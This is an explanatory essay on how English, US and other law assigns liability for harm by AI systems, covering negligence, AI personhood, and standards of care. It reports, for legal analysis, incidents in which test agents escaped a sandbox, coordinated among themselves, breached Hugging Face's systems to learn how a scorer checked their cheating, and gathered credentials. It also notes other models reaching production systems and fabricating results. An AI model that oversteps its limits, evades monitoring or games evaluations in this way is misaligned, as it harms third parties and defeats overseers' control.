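# AI systems, the legal standard of care, and the legal meaning of "rogue" behaviour

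## How the law assigns responsibility for harm, and what "rogue" means

Liability is legal responsibility for harm. A person or company that is liable for an injury, a financial loss or a damaged computer system usually has to pay compensation. In the United States and England, many of the rules come from judges' decisions in earlier cases, and they assume that the wrongdoer is a person or an organisation, such as a company, that can own money and be sued. That assumption is harder to apply to AI agents, which are software in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. An agent can therefore do things that its maker, owner and user never asked for.

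When an AI system's behaviour harms someone, two questions are often confused. The first is whether the system itself can owe anyone a duty to be careful. At present it cannot, because it is not a legal person. The second is whether a court can compare what the system did with what a careful person would have done, and make a human or a company pay if it fell short. The answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. Engineers measure bridges against a standard even though a bridge owes drivers no duty, and the owner may have to pay if the bridge falls short.

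### Negligence, strict liability and crime

Most of the argument about AI harm takes place within negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a café owner mops the floor at lunchtime and puts out no warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The customer has to show four things:

- Duty: the owner owed customers reasonable care for their safety.
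- Breach: the owner fell below that standard, since a reasonable café owner would have put out a sign or waited until closing time.
- Causation: with a sign, the customer would have walked around the puddle. If the customer fell because of a fainting fit, the claim fails here, however wet the floor was.
- Foreseeable harm: a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of this general kind. That is easy for a broken bone on a wet floor, and much harder if the customer also wants compensation for a winning lottery ticket that went unbought that afternoon.

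Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists these ingredients for English law. Keith's *Panel* (2026), a news report on an October discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, gives much the same list for the United States.

Suppose the café now has a floor-washing robot that starts washing at lunchtime without being told to. The customer's lawyer could argue that the owner was careless in choosing the robot, in setting it up, or in leaving it alone in a crowded room. That claim concerns only human conduct, and a court could hear it under existing law. Or the lawyer could argue that washing a crowded floor without warning is careless whoever does it, and that the owner is liable for the robot much as an employer is liable for a human cleaner. This second claim would succeed even if the owner had made no mistake, which is why it is much more contested.

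Negligence depends on fault, but under strict liability the injured person has to prove the harm and its source and does not have to prove carelessness or intent. A manufacturer whose defective kettle burns someone can be liable even if it carefully inspected every kettle. Legislatures and courts have reserved strict liability for particular kinds of things and activities, and it is still disputed whether AI software is one of them.

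All of this is civil law, in which the injured party sues, usually for money. In criminal law, the state prosecutes, the court can impose a fine or prison, and the prosecutor generally has to prove a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The difference matters a great deal when the immediate actor is software. The law firm HSF Kramer, writing about the breach described below, thought civil claims for the loss "may present fewer conceptual difficulties" than prosecution under English computer misuse law, since a civil court can look at who deployed the agent and what safeguards were missing. A criminal court would have to find that a person had the required knowledge or intention, and it is possible that no one did.

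### The UKJT Legal Statement

The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) in July 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to apply these categories to AI in English law. The UKJT is an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, and its members include two other judges, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*. Six lawyers drafted the statement, which the UKJT's page credits to Lavy, Munden and colleagues. They worked with a wider group of barristers, academics and practitioners, and consulted the public on a first draft in January and February 2026.

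Nobody has to follow the Statement. It is neither legislation nor a judgment, and an English court could reject any part of it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) nevertheless expects courts to consider it and to find it persuasive, and that seems right given who stands behind it and how few AI cases have reached a judgment. (Whittaker, who calls it authoritative, sat in the expert group, so that particular compliment deserves a small discount.)

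In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) set out three questions that the Statement answers: when developers and others in the supply chain are liable, when users are liable, and when professionals are liable for *not* using AI. The Statement covers only private law and harm that nobody set out to cause. It excludes criminal law, data protection, intellectual property and the use of AI by public authorities. It concludes that English law can handle most AI harm with its existing rules. As Mishcon de Reya quote it, the Statement finds "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures.

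The Statement defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", whereas most definitions describe a technique, such as machine learning, or a list of tasks. In Whittaker's summary, "autonomous" means that the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited ability to control the output. Since every AI system within the Statement's scope is therefore unpredictable to some degree, "rogue" must mean more in law than that a system did something unexpected.

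### Four uses of the word "rogue"

Journalists, engineers and lawyers use "rogue" for at least four situations, and the legal position differs in each.

In its mildest sense, "rogue" behaviour is malfunction, where a system does its assigned job badly. For example, a shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy, or a driving system misreads a road sign. Lawyers have long experience with products and services that don't work, and the main questions concern testing, warnings and who promised what.

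When a person misuses an AI system, the system may work perfectly. For example, someone tells an agent to break into a bank, and it does so. The person who gave the instruction is a wrongdoer, and the remaining dispute is whether anyone else, such as the developer, should share the blame.

A system can also overreach, meaning that it exceeds its instructions while pursuing a task a person set. Vos relays a Guardian account of an AI agent in Australia that had the job of booking gym classes and moved its user, Andrew, up the queue. Andrew wanted the class, but on this account the agent got it for him improperly.

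The last use of "rogue", familiar from fiction, is for a system that pursues a goal no person gave it. In practice this is hard to distinguish from overreach, because a system working on a long task sets itself many smaller goals, and some of them can end up far from the original request.

From here on, "rogue conduct" means an act by an AI system that no one requested and that crosses a limit set by its developer, deployer or user. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it into a product or service, and the user sets it a task. Both conditions are necessary. Agents constantly do unrequested things, as they are meant to, such as choosing which file to open first. A system can also cross its developer's limits because a user talked it into doing so, which is misuse. The definition therefore covers overreach and independent goals, but excludes misuse and plain malfunction. It applies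 whether or not the system has intentions. It is a working definition with no legal force, and whether any statute contains something similar is a separate matter. The definition is weak when the limit belongs to a third party, as the queue belonged to the gym in the case of Andrew's agent. A user who never told the agent to wait its turn has set a limit only if a court is willing to read one into the request.

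Some people object to the word "rogue" because they worry it moves attention from the company to the software. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), reports that some observers of the summer's incidents saw "human hubris, not rogue AI", because humans had decided to switch the safeguards off. The worry is fair when applied to headlines but has less force in court. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke told the panel that Keith covered.

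### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is useful for legal analysis because the break-in was large and well documented, and no human wanted it to happen.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On July 8, agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Two models took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, with the research model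 much more heavily involved.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, put the attack at more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had detected and contained the intrusion itself, had reported it to law enforcement, and did not yet know whose agents they were. Its later reconstruction, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes, covers about 17,600 actions. Outside investigators then looked at the agents' side of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood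 Research.)

The first legal commentaries appeared within days and relied on what the companies had disclosed by then, chiefly OpenAI (2026), a preliminary account dated July 21. On August 26, OpenAI published a fuller account and a technical report, and the METR and Redwood investigators published theirs. The August documents change the earlier account on three points, one of which matters a good deal for negligence.

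That one is what OpenAI knew. HSF Kramer, working from disclosures up to July 23, wrote that OpenAI "had no prior awareness" that its agents would act this way. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. But OpenAI's staff had seen the same kind of behaviour on a smaller scale for weeks. OpenAI's technical report gives the following chronology.

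| Date (2026) | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run that is misusing internal systems; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that an internal service has been deeply compromised, and take it offline |
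| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet and breach Hugging Face |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that the agents were its own |

About nine days passed between the start of the compromise and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were behind it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings in the earlier period and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not appreciate the significance of the message board that others had already seen.

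OpenAI's two August documents differ by one word on this point. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have triggered an earlier response". "Should" would be much more useful to a claimant, but it would not amount to an admission of negligence, because courts judge care by what a reasonable person would have done at the time, without hindsight.

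The blog post contains other evidence a claimant could use. OpenAI had tools for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product.

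The second correction is that the intrusion took longer than first reported. Cohen and colleagues described roughly 17,000 actions "in under two days", but the recovered actions run from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13, about four and a half days. That is still very fast for an intrusion of this size, but a monitoring team would have had more time to notice it.

The third concerns motive. In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, and Hugging Face inferred the same. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the tasks were impossible as set, and that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. Their messages show they believed an automated scorer would check *how* they had got those answers, and they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made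 no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. OpenAI's August post still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver, so the two accounts don't fully agree, though both describe cheating on a test.

On either account this is overreach. People at OpenAI asked the agents to exploit the test's target programs, and nobody asked them to touch another company. One agent noted in its written reasoning that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on; a few others called the activity unethical and declined to take part. Some of the behaviour also comes close to pursuing goals of the agents' own. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their assigned tasks and gathered access and credentials for what they called the "collective". Overreach still seems the better label, though an imperfect one, because the collective's main project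 was still to beat the test.

The evidence about what the agents did in July is fairly good, despite limits on the investigation. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at July 7 to 13. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators state that no redaction was important to their conclusions except where noted. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) adds that they had no access to the internal model and that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the activity logs. The evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI, the most likely defendant, and in a lawsuit the other side would demand the underlying emails.

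Hugging Face filed no such lawsuit. In late July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full record of the agents' activity for researchers to study. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that he also asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build defences. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* described the disclosure he wanted as "radical transparency". Without a lawsuit, lawyers have an unusually full set of facts but no court judgment on them.

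### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to review its own test records. About a week after the disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet after it had told the models they had no internet access. These cases fit the working definition less well, because a model that acts on a false statement from its developer may not have crossed any limit as the developer stated it.

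Two further incidents involved public bodies. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. Fortune reported in October that an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July.

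These incidents are not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from several of the big AI companies defied what their users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results. Many incidents of this kind would make poor negligence claims, however one judges the conduct, because negligence requires harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised servers and replace stolen credentials, but the Philadelphia tip was marked as spam, and it is hard to say what loss anyone could claim for it.

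## Whether an AI system can itself owe a legal duty

As far as is known, no court or legislature has made an AI system a legal person. A legal person is a human or an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties, own assets and appear in court as a defendant. Suppose a delivery company's van knocks down a garden wall. The wall's owner can sue the company, which can owe damages and pay them from its bank account. Like the van, an AI system cannot currently be sued, owe damages or own the money to pay them.

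*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes a legal division between subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which don't. When an object such as a dog or a kettle injures someone, courts look for a responsible subject, usually an owner or manufacturer. If they find none, the injury is an "act of god" and nobody pays. By 2025, every jurisdiction that had ruled on the matter classed AI systems as objects. The UKJT's work on English law starts from the same premise. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains that, in the consultation draft, responsibility for AI harm has to fall on a human or a company because the system has no legal personality. The legal status of AI systems doesn't seem to have changed in 2026, and several US states tried that year to make it permanent.

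Someone harmed by an AI agent therefore has fewer parties to sue. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the injured party can often sue both the agent and whoever hired them. With an AI agent, "there is no independent legal actor to absorb or share liability," according to *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, a note by the law firm Venable. In July, for example, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI but not the agents.

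### Two chatbot cases

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known decision on whether a company can deny responsibility for what its chatbot says. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for a partial refund within days, and spent months asking for it, even though an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

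Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

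The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of a thin argument by Air Canada, although some retellings, including Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), say the airline argued outright that its chatbot was one. The case is therefore weak evidence that companies are trying to use AI personhood to avoid liability. It is also a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and it concerned a malfunction, not rogue conduct.

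A Chinese court dealt with the personhood question more directly. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. He then pasted in the university's admissions information, and the chatbot generated an admission of error and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

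Zhejiang Legal Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) sets out the court's four reasons for holding that the promise had no legal effect:

- An AI system is not a "civil subject", roughly the Chinese term for a legal person, so it cannot make a binding declaration of its own or serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model to set or communicate a promise.
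- Social attitudes and trading habits did not yet give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it would stand behind whatever the model generated.

The court also rejected Liang's claim that the false information had harmed him. It found that the company had taken reasonable care, by displaying prominent warnings and using standard techniques for improving accuracy, and that Liang had proved no loss. Neither side appealed. The court announced the result in late December 2025, but the full judgment was still not public when the law firm King & Wood Mallesons wrote CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

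Neither the British Columbia tribunal nor the Hangzhou court accepted a chatbot as a person, yet one customer won and the other lost. The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's, while the Hangzhou court attributed them to no one. The facts explain much of the difference. Moffatt had actually lost money, and it is more reasonable to trust an airline's website about the airline's own refunds than to trust a chatbot that offers 100,000 yuan in the middle of an argument. Still, the Hangzhou case shows that denying personhood to an AI system does not by itself make the company pay.

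The court's third reason could also weaken with time. If businesses routinely let AI agents negotiate and buy things, a customer who relies on an agent's promise will look much more reasonable. (Liang's case was not a complete oddity. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a Chinese security guard whom an AI had offered 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company, with a proposed signing date.)

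### State laws against AI personhood

Some US legislators want to prevent companies from succeeding with the argument Rivers rejected. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill in Oklahoma, gave the example of a self-driving car company that blames a crash on the technology. He wanted the law to declare that AI is not a person so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", as Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reported.

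The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states with such laws or bills, including pending bills in Washington and South Carolina. Those below have the clearest content or progress.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Law since 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively |
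| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Passed both chambers in April 2026; reportedly signed |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, then apparently stalled |
| Ohio | Declares AI "nonsentient" and bars legal personhood | Bill |
| Missouri | Bars AI from owning property, being a person or spouse, or managing a company | Bill |
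| Kentucky | Would declare that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal responsibility | Planned for 2027 |

Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes the three older laws, and Pluribus News' *States want to clarify* describes the Ohio bill. Buczek's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (2026) describes the Kentucky plan. The sources conflict on whether the Tennessee bill was signed. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) recorded lopsided votes in both chambers, and its *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill, but the Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Maynard was looking in June for ways to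 bring back some of his ideas.

These measures change little for now, since no court was treating AI systems as persons. The Regulatory Review objects that the measures are premature and close the question permanently. A later legislature could reopen it by repealing the statute, but until then a ban would stop judges from developing the law case by case.

The bigger weakness is that a bare denial of personhood doesn't settle who is responsible for harm. Missouri's bill is the exception. According to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), it would make the owner or user responsible for any harm the AI caused and require developers to build safety mechanisms. In the July breach, OpenAI was the developer, owner and user, so it would be responsible under this rule. The rule is less attractive when applied to an ordinary customer such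 as Andrew, whose agent jumped the queue for a gym class. He might have to answer for software he had no means of inspecting. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's unclear definitions would lead to litigation.

### Companies, ships and electronic persons

Companies are legal persons even though they have no mind or body, so the case for AI personhood is better than Maynard suggested in saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Legislatures treat companies as persons because it is convenient for a group of investors to have one entity that owns the property, signs the contracts and answers claims. By the same reasoning, a legislature could register an advanced AI system, require it to have a fund, and let injured people sue it.

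This would help most when nobody was careless. If the maker and the owner of the café's floor-washing robot both took every reasonable precaution and the robot still flooded the floor, the customer with the broken wrist would have no negligence claim against either of them. Scholars call this a "responsibility gap", and a robot with its own fund would fill it.

In a resolution of February 16, 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These robots would be responsible for making good the damage they caused. The resolution was not legally binding, and the EU has not created any such status.

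A claimant can sometimes sue a ship itself, in an action *in rem* (against a thing). Alexander and colleagues argue that this procedure has little to do with personhood, although it looks like an even closer precedent. US courts have heard *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* and a case against some packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, and no judge thought that the casks or the powders had done anything wrong. The procedure lets a court decide what happens to a thing when its owner is absent or unknown. It works best when the thing is valuable and hard to replace, because the owner then has a reason to come to court to recover it. Seizing one copy of an AI model would put much less pressure on a developer that can run another.

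Alexander and colleagues make a similar point about rivers, some of which have acquired a form of legal personality. Strictly, the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. Under the company model, a legislature would likewise create an organisation around the AI software, and that organisation would owe the duties.

### Who would pay?

A right to sue is worth little if the defendant has no money. Lior calls AI entities "inherently insolvent" because they have no assets from which to pay. Personhood could therefore leave victims worse off. Suppose OpenAI had registered each of its agents as a separate person before the July test. Hugging Face might have faced about 700 penniless defendants, while OpenAI argued that it was no more liable for their acts than a shareholder is for a company's. Courts can disregard a company and hold the people behind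 it liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but Hugging Face would first have had to persuade a court to do the same here.

The natural reply is to make registration conditional on a capital fund or compulsory insurance. If each agent must have a fund of $1 million and one of them causes $100 million of damage, the fund leaves $99 million uncovered. If the developer is liable for that amount, personhood has changed very little; otherwise, the victim bears the loss.

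A bigger fund or a good insurance policy would narrow the gap, but the developer or the deployer would have to pay for it. A legislature can require them to insure without making the software a legal person, just as many countries require motorists to carry insurance without making the car one. This seems to defeat the argument for personhood as a way of compensating victims, although it leaves the case for compulsory insurance intact.

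The effect insurance would have on safety is less certain. Lior expects insurers to reward cautious customers and to price the risk better as they collect data, but warns that insured companies may take less care. Some of the forty-odd scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025 were more sceptical, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much in cybersecurity, which is arguably the closest existing market.

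Other opponents worry less about money than about losing control of AI. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for frontier AI systems, including the kind companies have, would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They recommend that humans stay in charge.

### Legal identity

Alexander and colleagues also think that company-style personhood is a poor fit for advanced AI, but they draw a very different conclusion. They distinguish two kinds of legal person. Companies are "fictional" persons created by a legal act, and a legislature or court can take away their rights. Humans are already persons, and a state merely recognises this. The United Nations calls this recognition "legal identity". It brings rights that a state cannot normally withdraw, such as the rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

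They tentatively propose legal identity for a small class of future AI systems that are sufficiently human-like and distinct from one another. Their argument depends on coherence, the requirement that the law as a whole make sense and not contradict itself, rather than on whether such systems have feelings. Robots might work beside people for years, and their owners might want to marry them, free them or leave them an inheritance, which nobody can do with an object. If courts kept classifying the robots as objects, they would have to invent one exception after another, and each country would probably invent different ones. Company-style personhood would not solve this for long, because a company is a fictional person and always depends on other people to act for it. Nor could a system start as a fictional person and later move to the kind of personhood they propose, since the two kinds have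 different sources.

A system with legal identity could presumably owe duties much as an adult does, though it would still need money to pay damages. If its rights included a right to life, a developer might need a court hearing before switching it off, even if it were dangerous, whereas no hearing is needed to switch off an object.

It is also unclear what would count as one person. In the July breach it could have been each agent, each of the two models or the whole "collective", and a court would have to choose before it could say who had broken a duty. Hoel and Aguirre think this swarm-like quality counts against personhood in general. They also treat consciousness as a requirement, which Alexander and colleagues deliberately avoid. Alexander and colleagues nevertheless agree with them that the systems of 2025 should remain objects.

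### Duties without personhood

Everything so far assumes that only a person can owe a duty. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) rejects that assumption and proposes that AI agents become "legal actors". The law attributes actions to a legal actor itself and imposes duties on it, but the actor need not have any rights.

Their argument starts from the fact that someone can have rights without having duties. Young children and people in comas have few or no duties because they can't reason about other people's rights and adjust their behaviour. An AI agent might have duties without rights. If it can read a law, work out what the law requires and act accordingly, it has the abilities needed to bear a duty, whether or not it has interests worth protecting. In reply to the objection that AI is only a tool, they compare it to a knife. We blame the stabber and not the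 knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Slavery is the obvious historical precedent for duties without rights, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge but reject as a model. Alexander and colleagues use the same history as a warning. Slave law treated people partly as persons and partly as property, which produced extreme contradictions and ultimately a war, and they expect other hybrid categories to fail too. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, offers a less troubling precedent, the entities without legal personality that exist in Spanish law. The slavery comparison is weaker if AI agents have no interests for the law to ignore, so much of this disagreement depends on whether they have interests.

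The proposal avoids the problem of the penniless defendant because nobody would collect damages from the AI. The duties work through design. Developers would have to build agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones, and the sanctions would fall on people and companies. O’Keefe and colleagues list several options:

- Developers could have a duty to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law.
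- Deployers could be strictly liable if their agents don't.
- In high-stakes settings, an agent could have to pass a test of its willingness to obey the law before anyone deploys it.

They are most confident about the last option for government agents, because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. They are uncertain how much advance regulation private companies should face.

Treating the agent as an actor would also matter for vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong. The employee must normally have committed a wrong, and Bristows reports the UKJT's draft view that an AI system cannot commit one. If the agent had its own duties, a court could find that it had broken them.

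The July breach gives the proposal some support. A few agents declined to take part, which shows that at least some could recognise a limit and act on it, but hundreds joined in. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already required its models to comply with applicable laws, though this rule covered the models behind its products and so perhaps not the internal research model. Even so, a statute that only told agents to obey the law would probably have achieved little. A test required before deployment might have come too late, because the agents escaped during testing. Of the options above, only the duty on developers clearly applies during testing.

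Another question is how strictly an agent should obey the law. Participants at the Cambridge workshop pointed out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and that an agent that never broke a rule could apply some laws more aggressively than legislators ever expected. O'Keefe and colleagues do not demand perfect obedience, and they put core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) ahead of more obscure rules. On that ordering, breaking into another company's servers is an easy case, but jumping a gym's queue is much harder because it isn't obvious that Andrew's agent broke any law.

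## Judging an AI system's conduct by a standard of care

A court that judges an AI system's conduct without giving the system any duties needs a benchmark, and most of the disagreement is about which one to use. Rhode Island legislators chose a careful human, while legal scholars have proposed other machines, accident rates and a set of safety features.

Negligence law suits software better than one might expect, because it already ignores most of what a defendant was thinking or able to do. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English case about a haystack that caught fire and burned a neighbour's cottages, the court held the defendant to an ordinary person's standard, even though the defence argued that this was unfair because he lacked normal intelligence. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) notes that modern drivers generally can't escape liability by pointing to slow reflexes or poor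 eyesight either. If a court can judge a person's driving without asking whether they were capable of better, it can judge a machine's the same way. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) suggests that engineers could even use the legal standard of reasonable behaviour as a technical goal.

### Self-driving cars

Driving law has gone furthest in judging an AI system's conduct by a standard of care. Courts have judged human drivers for more than a century, and a self-driving car does the same job on the same roads.

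On December 7, 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle behind a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco. Nilsson alleged that the person in the driver's seat commanded the car to change into the left lane, and that as Nilsson rode forward into the space it had moved out of, the car suddenly veered back and knocked him down. In January 2018 he sued General Motors for negligence, in what Courthouse News' *Self-Driving Injury* described as possibly the first lawsuit of its kind.

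Nilsson's complaint, which his lawyers at Lemberg Law quote, alleged that GM owed him a duty of care and breached it because the vehicle itself "drove in such a negligent manner" that it veered out of its lane. The case is interesting because the complaint based GM's breach on the car's own conduct.

GM gave a different account. According to an accident report quoted in Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018), Nilsson had just ridden between two vehicles, moved into the centre lane, touched the side of the Bolt, wobbled and fell. The two sides settled within about five months, as The Star's *GM settles lawsuit with motorcyclist hit by self-driving car* (2018) reported, and GM admitted no fault. No judge therefore ruled on whether a car can drive negligently. But the dispute was about who had moved into whose lane, which a jury could have decided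 without learning anything about the car's software.

No reported US decision since then seems to have adopted Nilsson's theory. Claimants have other ways to sue, and they may prefer to claim that the product was defective. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), for instance, a Miami jury considered whether Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings about it were defective.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. These principles must aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, which compares a driver with a "competent and careful" one. The principles must also aim to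 make the roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

The Act uses the benchmark to decide which vehicles may drive themselves, not who pays after a crash. A 2018 statute makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, whether or not it drove carelessly. The new benchmark has also seen little use. The government began collecting evidence for the safety principles in June 2025 and was then aiming to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

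### The Rhode Island bills

Legislators in Rhode Island tried to extend the human benchmark from driving to AI in general. Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the first two versions in 2025. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu said the legislation was for cases "when an AI system misbehaves and does something harmful that the user never intended". The sponsors worried that victims often have no claim against such a user, who did nothing wrong, and have trouble proving that the developer was careless. In February 2026 Carson and three colleagues introduced a broader version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), numbered H 8052.

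The bill H 8052 would make developers liable for injuries caused by their AI systems, "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", if two conditions hold. The first is that the system's conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". The second is that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended that conduct or caused it through negligence. A developer is anyone who trains an AI system or fine-tunes an existing one (adjusts it with additional data). The bill excludes defamation.

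This is an unusual mixture of strict liability and a standard of care. The developer is liable however careful it was, but only if the system's conduct falls below a human standard. A human cleaner who washed the café's floor at lunchtime without a sign would be negligent. If the robot did the same, and the café owner had set it up properly and supervised it sensibly, the developer would pay, even if it had tested the robot for years.

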